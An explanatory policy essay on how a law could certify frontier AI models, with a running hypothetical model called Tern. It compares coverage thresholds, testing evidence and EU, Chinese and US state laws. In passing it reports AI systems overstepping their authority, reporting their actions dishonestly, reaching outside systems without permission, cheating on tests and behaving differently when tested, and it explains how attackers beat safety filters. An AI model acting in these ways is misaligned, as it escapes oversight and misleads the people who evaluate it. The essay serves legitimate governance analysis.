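Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the developer's spending. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They leave open what covered companies would have to do, which could range from publishing information to undergoing inspections as strict as those at nuclear plants. Ball co-wrote the proposal before joining the White House science office.

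One argument for certifying companies rather than individual models is that the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the models do, and legislators can follow a budget more easily than a training method. A second argument is that many risks do not come from a single model. A company may fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or miss an employee who plans sabotage. It may also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold, as one powerful system.

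A rule for companies also avoids much of the dispute about which changes make a model new. Harrow would report any major new abilities in its systems at regular intervals, and report big decisions between those dates, whether it called the result a new model or an update. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure inside the firm can make a safe product risky overnight. Tern can also change in this way after release, unlike a pill that has left the factory.

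One objection is that a developer could split itself into several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. Their reply is convincing for companies within the regulator's reach, but less so for a foreign group whose accounts the regulator cannot inspect.

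The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would then not be enough. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules and that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but they admit they have no very good answer for the models behind the frontier. That is a large gap in a certification scheme, since an attacker could use a slightly older model if it is good enough.

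Tern's customers would also learn little about Tern from a certificate for a company. But the law could select developers by size and then require them to have each of their most capable models examined.

Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, combines compute and company size. A developer is covered if

- it develops models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and
- it either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

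The second condition exempts small companies, even those that train a large or very capable model. The Chinese company Z.ai is a likely example. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated its GLM-5.2 model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, so Anthropic's test would exempt the company unless it spends more than $1 billion a year on research. If its revenue kept doubling every year, it would not pass $500 million until 2028.

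The compute condition exempts some developers regardless of their revenue. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 3% below the threshold. CAISI judged it to be about eight months behind the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a capability threshold may then make sense. Epoch's estimate and CAISI's judgment suggest that such a threshold already makes sense.

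### Models that never leave the company

A law that takes effect only when a model is released will miss internal deployment, such as Harrow's three months of work with Tern, whichever trigger it uses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why internal use may be riskier than public use. Companies often give their researchers versions of a model that comply with any request. An internal model may also read confidential code, change the company's systems and start training runs, which no outside customer could ask it to do.

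Such a model can also help build its successor. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive said AI was writing about 90% of the company's code. A model with a hidden fault could pass it on to later models before an inspector has seen any of them.

Existing legal language leaves room for argument about whether it covers models used only inside a company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* examined more than 20 legal texts and found that "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release in most of them. Yet *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats whether the European law applies to internal use as an open question. Kwon and Casper found that a proposed US law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators act only after external release, although it lists loss of control among the risks to assess.

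A law could close this gap by applying as soon as employees start using a model for real work. Enforcement would be harder, because internal use produces no customer complaints or press reports, and a regulator may not know the model exists. Compute and company size are more useful criteria here than capability, since a regulator can ask a data centre about a large training run and identify a large developer without knowing its models.

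Anthropic's framework would require covered developers to publish risk reports at least every six months. The reports would have to include internal models that are substantially riskier than those the developers sell. This would be an improvement, but Tern's three months of internal work could begin and end between two reports. For the most capable models, Harrow should have to notify the agency before internal use begins.

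### How often would a threshold need revision?

If only frontier models should need a certificate, a compute threshold has to rise over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 (range 61 to 528) by 2030. It assumed that the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, a threshold would have to rise tenfold about every 18 months to keep pace with the largest runs.

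If the threshold is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, it has to fall, because that ability gets cheaper. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this happens within months:

- Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the closed frontier on average between January and May 2026, or six months on a stricter count.
- On cyberattack skills, UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, measured gaps of four to five months for two open-weight models, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026.
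- In August 2025, models that run on a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before, according to Epoch AI.

The true delays may be somewhat longer, since developers of open-weight models may tune them to public tests, and leading companies do not release all their best models. But even a one-year delay would give a legislature little time to act.

No single compute threshold can serve both purposes, which may be one reason experts disagree so widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, which would begin regulation at levels from 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP and make training illegal at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that lowering the threshold may not be enough if developers learn to spread a large training run across many small, unmonitored data centres.

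Spending thresholds also become outdated. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and at a yearly rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A $1 billion threshold might have missed Anthropic in 2023 and is now a small fraction of what a leading developer spends. Adjusting the threshold for inflation, as Anthropic proposes for its revenue figure, would make little difference when spending grows this fast.

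A threshold based on a specific dangerous ability would need the fewest changes, because a model that can plan an attack on a power grid is still dangerous after a better one appears. Testers would still have to replace tests that become too easy or leak into training data. An agency that wants to cover only the most capable models could instead include every model that scores within a fixed margin of the best one, so that the threshold rises automatically as the best score does. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index rises by about 14 points a year, so a margin of 8 points would cover roughly the last seven months of progress.

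Anthropic recommends that an agency review the criteria at least once a year. But a dangerous ability could reach exempt developers within four to eight months, before the next annual review. A review every six months would fit the evidence better, and the agency would also need the power to add individual models to the list as soon as test results justify it.

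## What evidence can show that a model is safe enough?

An agency that adds models to its list based on test results has to know how far it can trust those results. For Tern, it could demand four kinds of test and an argument that connects them.

Capability tests measure what Tern can do, such as finding flaws in software or spotting the mistake in a laboratory protocol. They are the easiest to repeat, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to get Tern to show the ability. Attacks on safeguards measure how much skill and time it takes to get past Tern's refusals and filters. Human trials compare people with and without access to Tern, and are the most direct evidence of what the model adds to a person's abilities. Behavioural tests examine what Tern does when nobody is trying to misuse it, such as whether it reports its work honestly or takes actions that the user never approved.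 The safety case is the argument that connects these results.

### A safety case for one claim

Suppose Harrow claims that Tern gives novices no serious help with biological weapons. Nobody can test that claim as it stands, because it doesn't define "novice" or "serious help", or specify which version of Tern it covers. A testable version might be that, over the next six months, people without laboratory training who use Tern through Harrow's service will be at most 1.5 times as likely to complete the key laboratory steps as people who have only the internet. The limit of 1.5 is invented. The agency should set the actual limit before the trial, because otherwise Harrow could choose one that its results happen to meet.

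The case could then have four steps.

| Step | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Tern gives little help even without safeguards | A trial of novices with and without an unfiltered Tern | Too few participants, or participants who use Tern badly |
| B. The safeguards block the help that matters | Weeks of attacks by biologists and jailbreak specialists | A new jailbreak |
| C. Harrow notices and closes a breach quickly | Unannounced drills with testers posing as customers | Attackers who spread their questions over many accounts |
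| D. Nobody can run Tern without the safeguards | An inspection of the protection against theft | A stolen copy, or a decision to publish the weights |

The claim holds if A is true, or if B, C and D are all true. If the agency is 90% confident in each of B, C and D, and its doubts about them are unrelated, it should be only about 73% confident in all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If Harrow publishes Tern's weights, D will be false and the claim will depend on A alone. An open-weight model therefore needs strong evidence for A.

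### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind shows how hard that evidence is to get. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together represent the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

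Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial was too small to show that the models were harmless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need roughly 300 people in each group.

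Other measures suggested that the models helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

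If these had been Tern's results, Harrow's claim would fail, because the interval extends well above the limit of 1.5. With a limit of 3, it would pass. The trial results cannot determine which limit the agency should choose, because that depends on how much extra risk the public should accept.

The trial also shows why a high score on a biology test is poor evidence that a model would make novices dangerous. The models in the trial came from families that outperform experts on some written tests, but they often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and reagents, and a novice may not recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A trained biologist might have got much more out of the same models, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. The result is also out of date, because it was published six months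 after the last session and developers have since released far more capable models.

### Models that outgrow their tests

Since a trial like this is too slow to repeat for every version of Tern, an agency would rely mostly on capability tests. One of the best-known measures is the time horizon, developed by METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In a November METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If the horizon keeps doubling at that pace, it will grow about tenfold in a year, so tasks well beyond today's models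 could be too easy for next year's.

When a model completes nearly every task in a test set, testers can tell that its time horizon is long but not how long. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. As a result, METR could only place the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 between 5 and 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If the law required a certificate for models with horizons above 24 hours, nobody could tell whether that model needed one.

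Harder tests are expensive because people have to do the tasks first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting each task. This would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of designing the tasks. An agency could afford this, but might have to do it again within a year.

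The scores also depend on choices unrelated to the model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the normal difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. An agency can use the trend to decide how often to review its rules, but a single model's horizon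 is too uncertain for deciding whether that model passes.

The evidence above concerns tasks that a computer can mark. Many dangerous activities also require judgement, such as deciding which of several failing experiments to continue, and such decisions often have no answer key. METR had models design new AI evaluations, which its staff then scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the staff considered none of the designs useful. They rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

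Performance in real work is lower than the time horizon suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves a model to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do. The comparison with benchmarks is loose, because the tasks differ and OpenAI estimated both their length and the success rate. Naam's point probably applies to biology, where the trial of novices found a similar gap. It is less reassuring for cyberattacks, because an attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, and models score best on tasks like this.

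Capability tests become less useful for clearing models as models get better at passing them. If a model fails an easy virology test after a serious effort to draw the ability out, it probably cannot help much with a virus. Once a model passes every available test, the agency can no longer use them to rule out the danger, and Harrow has to rely on safeguards instead.

### How many clean trials are enough?

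Suppose that the agency wants to be 95% confident that Tern's safeguards fail on fewer than 1 in 100,000 dangerous requests. Testers send *n* requests and Tern refuses them all. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the agency cannot yet rule out is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

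The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The earlier figure for drug trials uses the same rule. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the testers need about 300,000 trials in which no request gets through. If one does, they need about 474,000 trials in total.

Checking 300,000 answers by hand, at five minutes each, would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. In practice, another AI model would do most of the checking. But a model that misses one harmful answer in ten would miss some of the failures the exercise is meant to find.

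Even a safeguard that fails on average once in 100,000 attempts offers little protection against someone who can automate requests. An attacker would have about a 10% chance of at least one success in 10,000 independent attempts, and about a 63% chance in 100,000.

Real attackers do better than this because they learn from each refusal and change their next request, so their attempts are not independent and the chance of success rises as they go. Suppose one unusual style of request always defeats Tern's filter, but only one request in a million has that style. A random sample of 300,000 requests would miss it about 74% of the time. An attacker who discovers it can succeed on every request and tell others how to do the same, so the average failure rate is almost useless for predicting how often that attacker will succeed.

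The testers' own trials may not be independent either. If they generate 300,000 requests by rewording 200 basic questions, and Tern responds the same way to every version of a question, they have effectively run only 200 trials. The upper bound is then 3/200, or 1.5%, not 1 in 100,000.

For deliberate misuse, the agency should therefore measure how much effort it takes to jailbreak the model. It could hire several teams, give them the tools and time that a serious attacker would have, and record how many hours each needs to find a reliable jailbreak. A result such as "four of five teams found no reliable jailbreak within 200 hours" describes the threat better than a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, though it is much less impressive. The large random sample remains useful for accidental failures, such as bad medical advice to ordinary users.

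### What happens when an imperfect test meets mostly safe models?

A test that usually gives the right answer can still be wrong about most of the models it fails. Suppose that 5 models in every 100 are dangerous, and that a test fails 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Among 200 models, it would fail 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 19 of the 190 safe ones, so 19 of the 28 models that failed would be safe.

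| | Fail the test | Pass the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

Out of 200 models, the agency would hold back 28 on average, of which only 9 would be dangerous and one more dangerous model would get through. The other 19 held back would be safe, so about two-thirds of the developers whose models fail would have a justified complaint. Safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a small error rate among them produces more failures.

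A second test of the 28 models would reduce the complaints. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, the agency would hold back about 10 models, 8 of them dangerous. But it would also release about one of the dangerous models that the first test had caught. And two tests of the same ability are likely to make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds little.

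Nineteen false alarms would be tolerable if a failed test meant that Harrow had to wait two weeks for a closer examination, but hard to defend if it meant abandoning the model. Failing a cheap test should therefore lead to a more thorough one, and only failing the thorough test should lead to a refusal. The 5% share of dangerous models is also an assumption, because nobody knows how many frontier models are dangerous. If only 1 in 100 were, about eleven in twelve failures would be false alarms.

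### Tests of behaviour

The clearest recent case of a failed test stopping a release came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in internal testing. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but worse than the previous model at being honest about its actions and asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

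In The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says that the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short on staying within its authority. Capability tests alone would have made it look like an improvement. The two results are connected, because a model that persists when it meets an obstacle finishes more work but is also more likely to get around obstacles that somebody put there on purpose. An agency that judged models only on how rarely they overstep could approve models that give up too easily, so it would have to test for both problems.

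An agency could copy OpenAI's method of comparing the model with its predecessor. This requires only running the same tests on both models, not an absolute measure of honesty. But it assumes that the older model was safe enough, which was doubtful because several companies' models had reached real outside systems during tests that summer. OpenAI also set its own standard, and a competitor with the same results could lawfully have set a lower one. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a certifier would have wanted to see how it and the two earlier models scored on the same tests.

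Another weakness of all behavioural tests is that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. If Tern does this, 300,000 clean trials are evidence only of how it behaves when tested. Evaluators have begun to check for this behaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR examined the model's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that this was unlikely, although the review also found many cases of the model cheating. METR's confidence rested partly on OpenAI's answers to questions about how the company had built and tested the model. An agency should be able to verify such answers from the developer's records, and should compare test results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

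### Can a law require measurements that do not exist?

One objection to certification laws is that, given these gaps, they would demand evidence that nobody can yet produce. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, raises this objection to a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The framework would require developers to assess severe risks and hire auditors, and CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release.

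Khan points out that there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. Evaluators have not agreed on methods even for cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI's text also does not define "severe risk", although its evaluation duties and liability rules depend on the term. As a precedent, Khan cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Four years after it passed, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

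The reply is that requiring measurements can lead people to develop them. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop the missing methods with developers, academic researchers and security agencies, and would fund independent assessors. Evaluation before release would become compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. Drug regulation supports this reply, if Kapczynski is right that companies researched how drugs work because an agency gave them a reason to.

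METR has also published some measurements of recursive self-improvement since Khan wrote. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. A law could let an agency see and compare such evidence from every large developer, but that would not make the evidence easier to interpret.

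The reply is convincing where the obstacle is money, access or the lack of a common definition. A legal requirement could secure funding for a trial with 600 novices instead of 153, or make every developer face the same team of attackers for the same number of hours. The reply is much less convincing for loss of control, because researchers do not yet know what result would show that a model is safe. For that risk, a law could require developers to report what they find and to limit what the model can do, without setting a pass mark.

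OpenAI's framework would also override state laws on the same risks. Khan's main worry is that Congress could do this in a day, while the methods to replace those laws would take years to develop. A duty to publish reports on safety tests need not wait for those methods. Khan considers it the part of the proposal most ready to use, because companies already publish such reports and existing laws provide templates. The state rules could stay in force until the federal tests work.

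Someone also has to write the test methods. Developers have much of the expertise and would supply many of the measurements, so they could shape the test their own models have to pass. Khan does not want to exclude developers, but proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over their content.

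## What do laws already in force require?

Most existing laws work around the lack of test methods by letting developers choose their own tests. They differ in what developers must do before release and in what officials can do if the results are bad.

### Europe's duties for the largest models

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can also designate a model below that threshold as carrying systemic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a US think tank's comparison of nine frameworks, notes that lighter duties, mainly technical documentation and a copyright policy, apply from about 10²³ FLOP.

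Tern is far above the higher threshold. Harrow would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross it, which normally happens during development. Harrow would then also have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission gives providers of models that were already on the market by then until August 2027 to comply.

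The Act does not specify which tests Harrow must run or what result is good enough. Most of that detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice. A company that signs the Code writes a framework stating which risks it considers acceptable, and promises to go ahead with a model only if the model stays within those limits. Before the model goes on sale, the company sends the AI Office a report with its evidence. The report is close to the safety case described in the previous section, except that Harrow can start selling the model without waiting for an answer.

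The Code also requires outside evaluators. CSIS says a company can do without them if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it cannot find suitable experts. Companies complained that the requirement went beyond the Act even with these exceptions. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risks, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The second exception could become important because few people can test a frontier model and developers compete to hire them.

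Signing a code of practice has limited legal value. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, states that these codes do not create a presumption that signatories comply with the law. A company can still rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate. Under *Article 55* of the Act, a company that neither follows an approved code nor meets a European standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. Meta chose this option in 2025 when it declined to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

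### What can the Commission do about a dangerous model?

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year, but it has been able to since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, its new powers include demanding documents, testing a model, requiring safeguards and imposing fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If Harrow had a turnover of €2 billion, it could owe up to €60 million.

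If an outside expert warned the AI Office that Tern can plan attacks on hospitals' computer systems, the Office would probably begin with an informal discussion. The European Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it prefers such discussions and will use its formal powers when discussion is not enough. The Office could next demand Harrow's test records. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can fine a company for refusing such a demand, even without proving any other breach. The Office could then test Tern itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

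If the tests confirm the warning, Article 93 lets the Commission request that Harrow add safeguards, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model. Harrow can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding. The Commission can fine a company that does not comply with a request, but a rich company could decide to pay the fine and keep selling, at least for a while. And if Harrow had published Tern's weights, a recall would not reach copies that others had already downloaded.

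The Commission has stronger powers over some products built on a model. The July amendment makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot that Harrow builds on Tern. If such a system breaks the Act, the Office can order corrections and take it off the market. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €274,000 for a company with annual turnover of €2 billion. Its inspectors may enter business premises and seal records, but only inside the Union. Harrow keeps its staff in Canada and its servers in Norway, so inspectors could do little without help from those countries.

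Staffing may limit how much of this the EU AI Office can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The study recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With fewer, the Office will probably have to choose which developers' reports to check closely.

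### One harm with a mandatory safeguard

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned certain systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers "nudification" apps and can also apply to general-purpose products. According to the European Union, a company breaks it by selling a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images, unless the company has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

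This is a safety standard for general-purpose systems, and it applies from the first day of sale. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. The standard is easier to enforce than one for biological weapons, because an investigator can type in a request and see whether the system produces the forbidden image. The company still needs nobody's permission to launch, but it risks the authorities later finding its safeguards inadequate.

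### The certificate for high-risk systems

The part of the AI Act that most resembles certification applies to uses of AI, not to general-purpose models themselves. If a French employer uses a system built on Tern to rank job applicants, the system counts as high-risk. Before selling it, its provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets rules on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Harrow would not need to complete this assessment for Tern itself.

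For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and lending, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside examiner. According to the July amendment, the only listed uses that can currently require an independent body are biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. AI inside a product such as a medical device follows the rules for that product, which often require an independent body. The AI Office is now responsible for outside assessments of the systems it supervises, but it must delegate the work to approved bodies, and the provider pays.

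None of this is compulsory yet. The amendment postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. Legislators wrote the duty before anyone had worked out how to test for it, and Khan worries that OpenAI's federal proposal would do the same.

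The delay also gives companies a reason to sell early. If a company puts one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type afterwards without an assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption may last many years for a lift controller, but it should be much shorter for a product built on Tern, provided that regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change.

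### China's filing procedure

China requires official clearance before launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in effect since August 2023, cover services for the public in mainland China that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that includes general chatbots. The requirement applies regardless of training compute, but a company that only uses a model internally does not need clearance.

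The provider first tests its service against a national technical standard, or hires someone to do so. It then applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The application includes the test results and information about the training data. Officials also try the service themselves, and if they are satisfied, they pass the application to the national office, which can ask for changes or issue a filing number. The regulator publishes a list of the services that have filing numbers. An app that only connects to a model already on the list goes through a simpler local registration.

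Unlike the European and American laws, the Chinese procedure has numerical pass marks. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, the tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions. Without the last rule, a model that refused everything would pass.

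These marks are easy to check but not very strict. A service could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, while the previous section considered a target of one failure in 100,000. The questions also mostly test the content of answers, including politically sensitive content, so a high mark is little evidence about whether the model can break into a computer network.

The regulator counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. That is roughly 15 to 20 new filings a month. So a government can examine many AI services before launch, at least when the test is standardised and narrow. These figures don't show that officials could examine frontier models for biological or cyber risks at the same speed.

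The authorities can order a provider to correct a fault and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data, provide for fines.

### Three American states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

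If Harrow is large, it must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and update it every year. Before it deploys Tern or a substantially modified version, it must publish a report on the model's abilities, limits and safety assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Every three months it must send that office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. This last requirement applies to Harrow's three months of private work with Tern, which European law may or may not cover.

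Harrow does the testing and only has to disclose how far outsiders were involved. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage risks that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, so a developer with weak tests can comply by describing them accurately.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its compliance or fails to report an incident. The law does not let any official block or withdraw a model. The fine is small for the companies it covers. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic is spending on computing at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, so $1 million would pay for about 13 minutes of it.

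Enforcing a company's own promises can also discourage it from promising much. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adds that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the same design, because choosing disclosure over approval leaves room to experiment. Both describe the law accurately, but they disagree about whether developers can be trusted to choose adequate safeguards while the state gathers evidence.

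California had considered much stricter rules. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely and imposed duties on data centres. CSIS found that none of the later state bills it examined kept the shutdown requirement. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

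New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text dropped that ban, along with mandatory outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and coverage of distilled models. It closely resembles SB 53 and uses the same thresholds. Developers normally have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

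Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, follows the same pattern of published frameworks and incident reports, but also makes outside evaluation compulsory. It is the best available test of whether enough qualified evaluators exist. The European Code does not test this, because it makes an exception for companies that cannot find any.

CSIS concludes that the state bills that became law were the ones that mirrored what companies already did. Such a law makes it harder for a company to stop publishing when publication becomes embarrassing, but it does little to make a careless developer's model safer.

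CSIS also estimated that the revenue and compute thresholds would cover only OpenAI and xAI, because Epoch AI listed just three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026. That estimate is almost certainly too low, since developers of the newest models rarely publish their training compute, and Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 before the law took effect.

### California's first year

*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the fullest study of SB 53 so far. It describes the law as a response to a dilemma in which legislating early may lock in bad rules and waiting may expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and is meant to give officials the means to verify it.

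The risks became much less hypothetical during the law's first year. Singer and colleagues point to models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A reporting system should capture events like these. Singer and colleagues also list basic questions that California still has to settle, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a company's framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that automates AI research.

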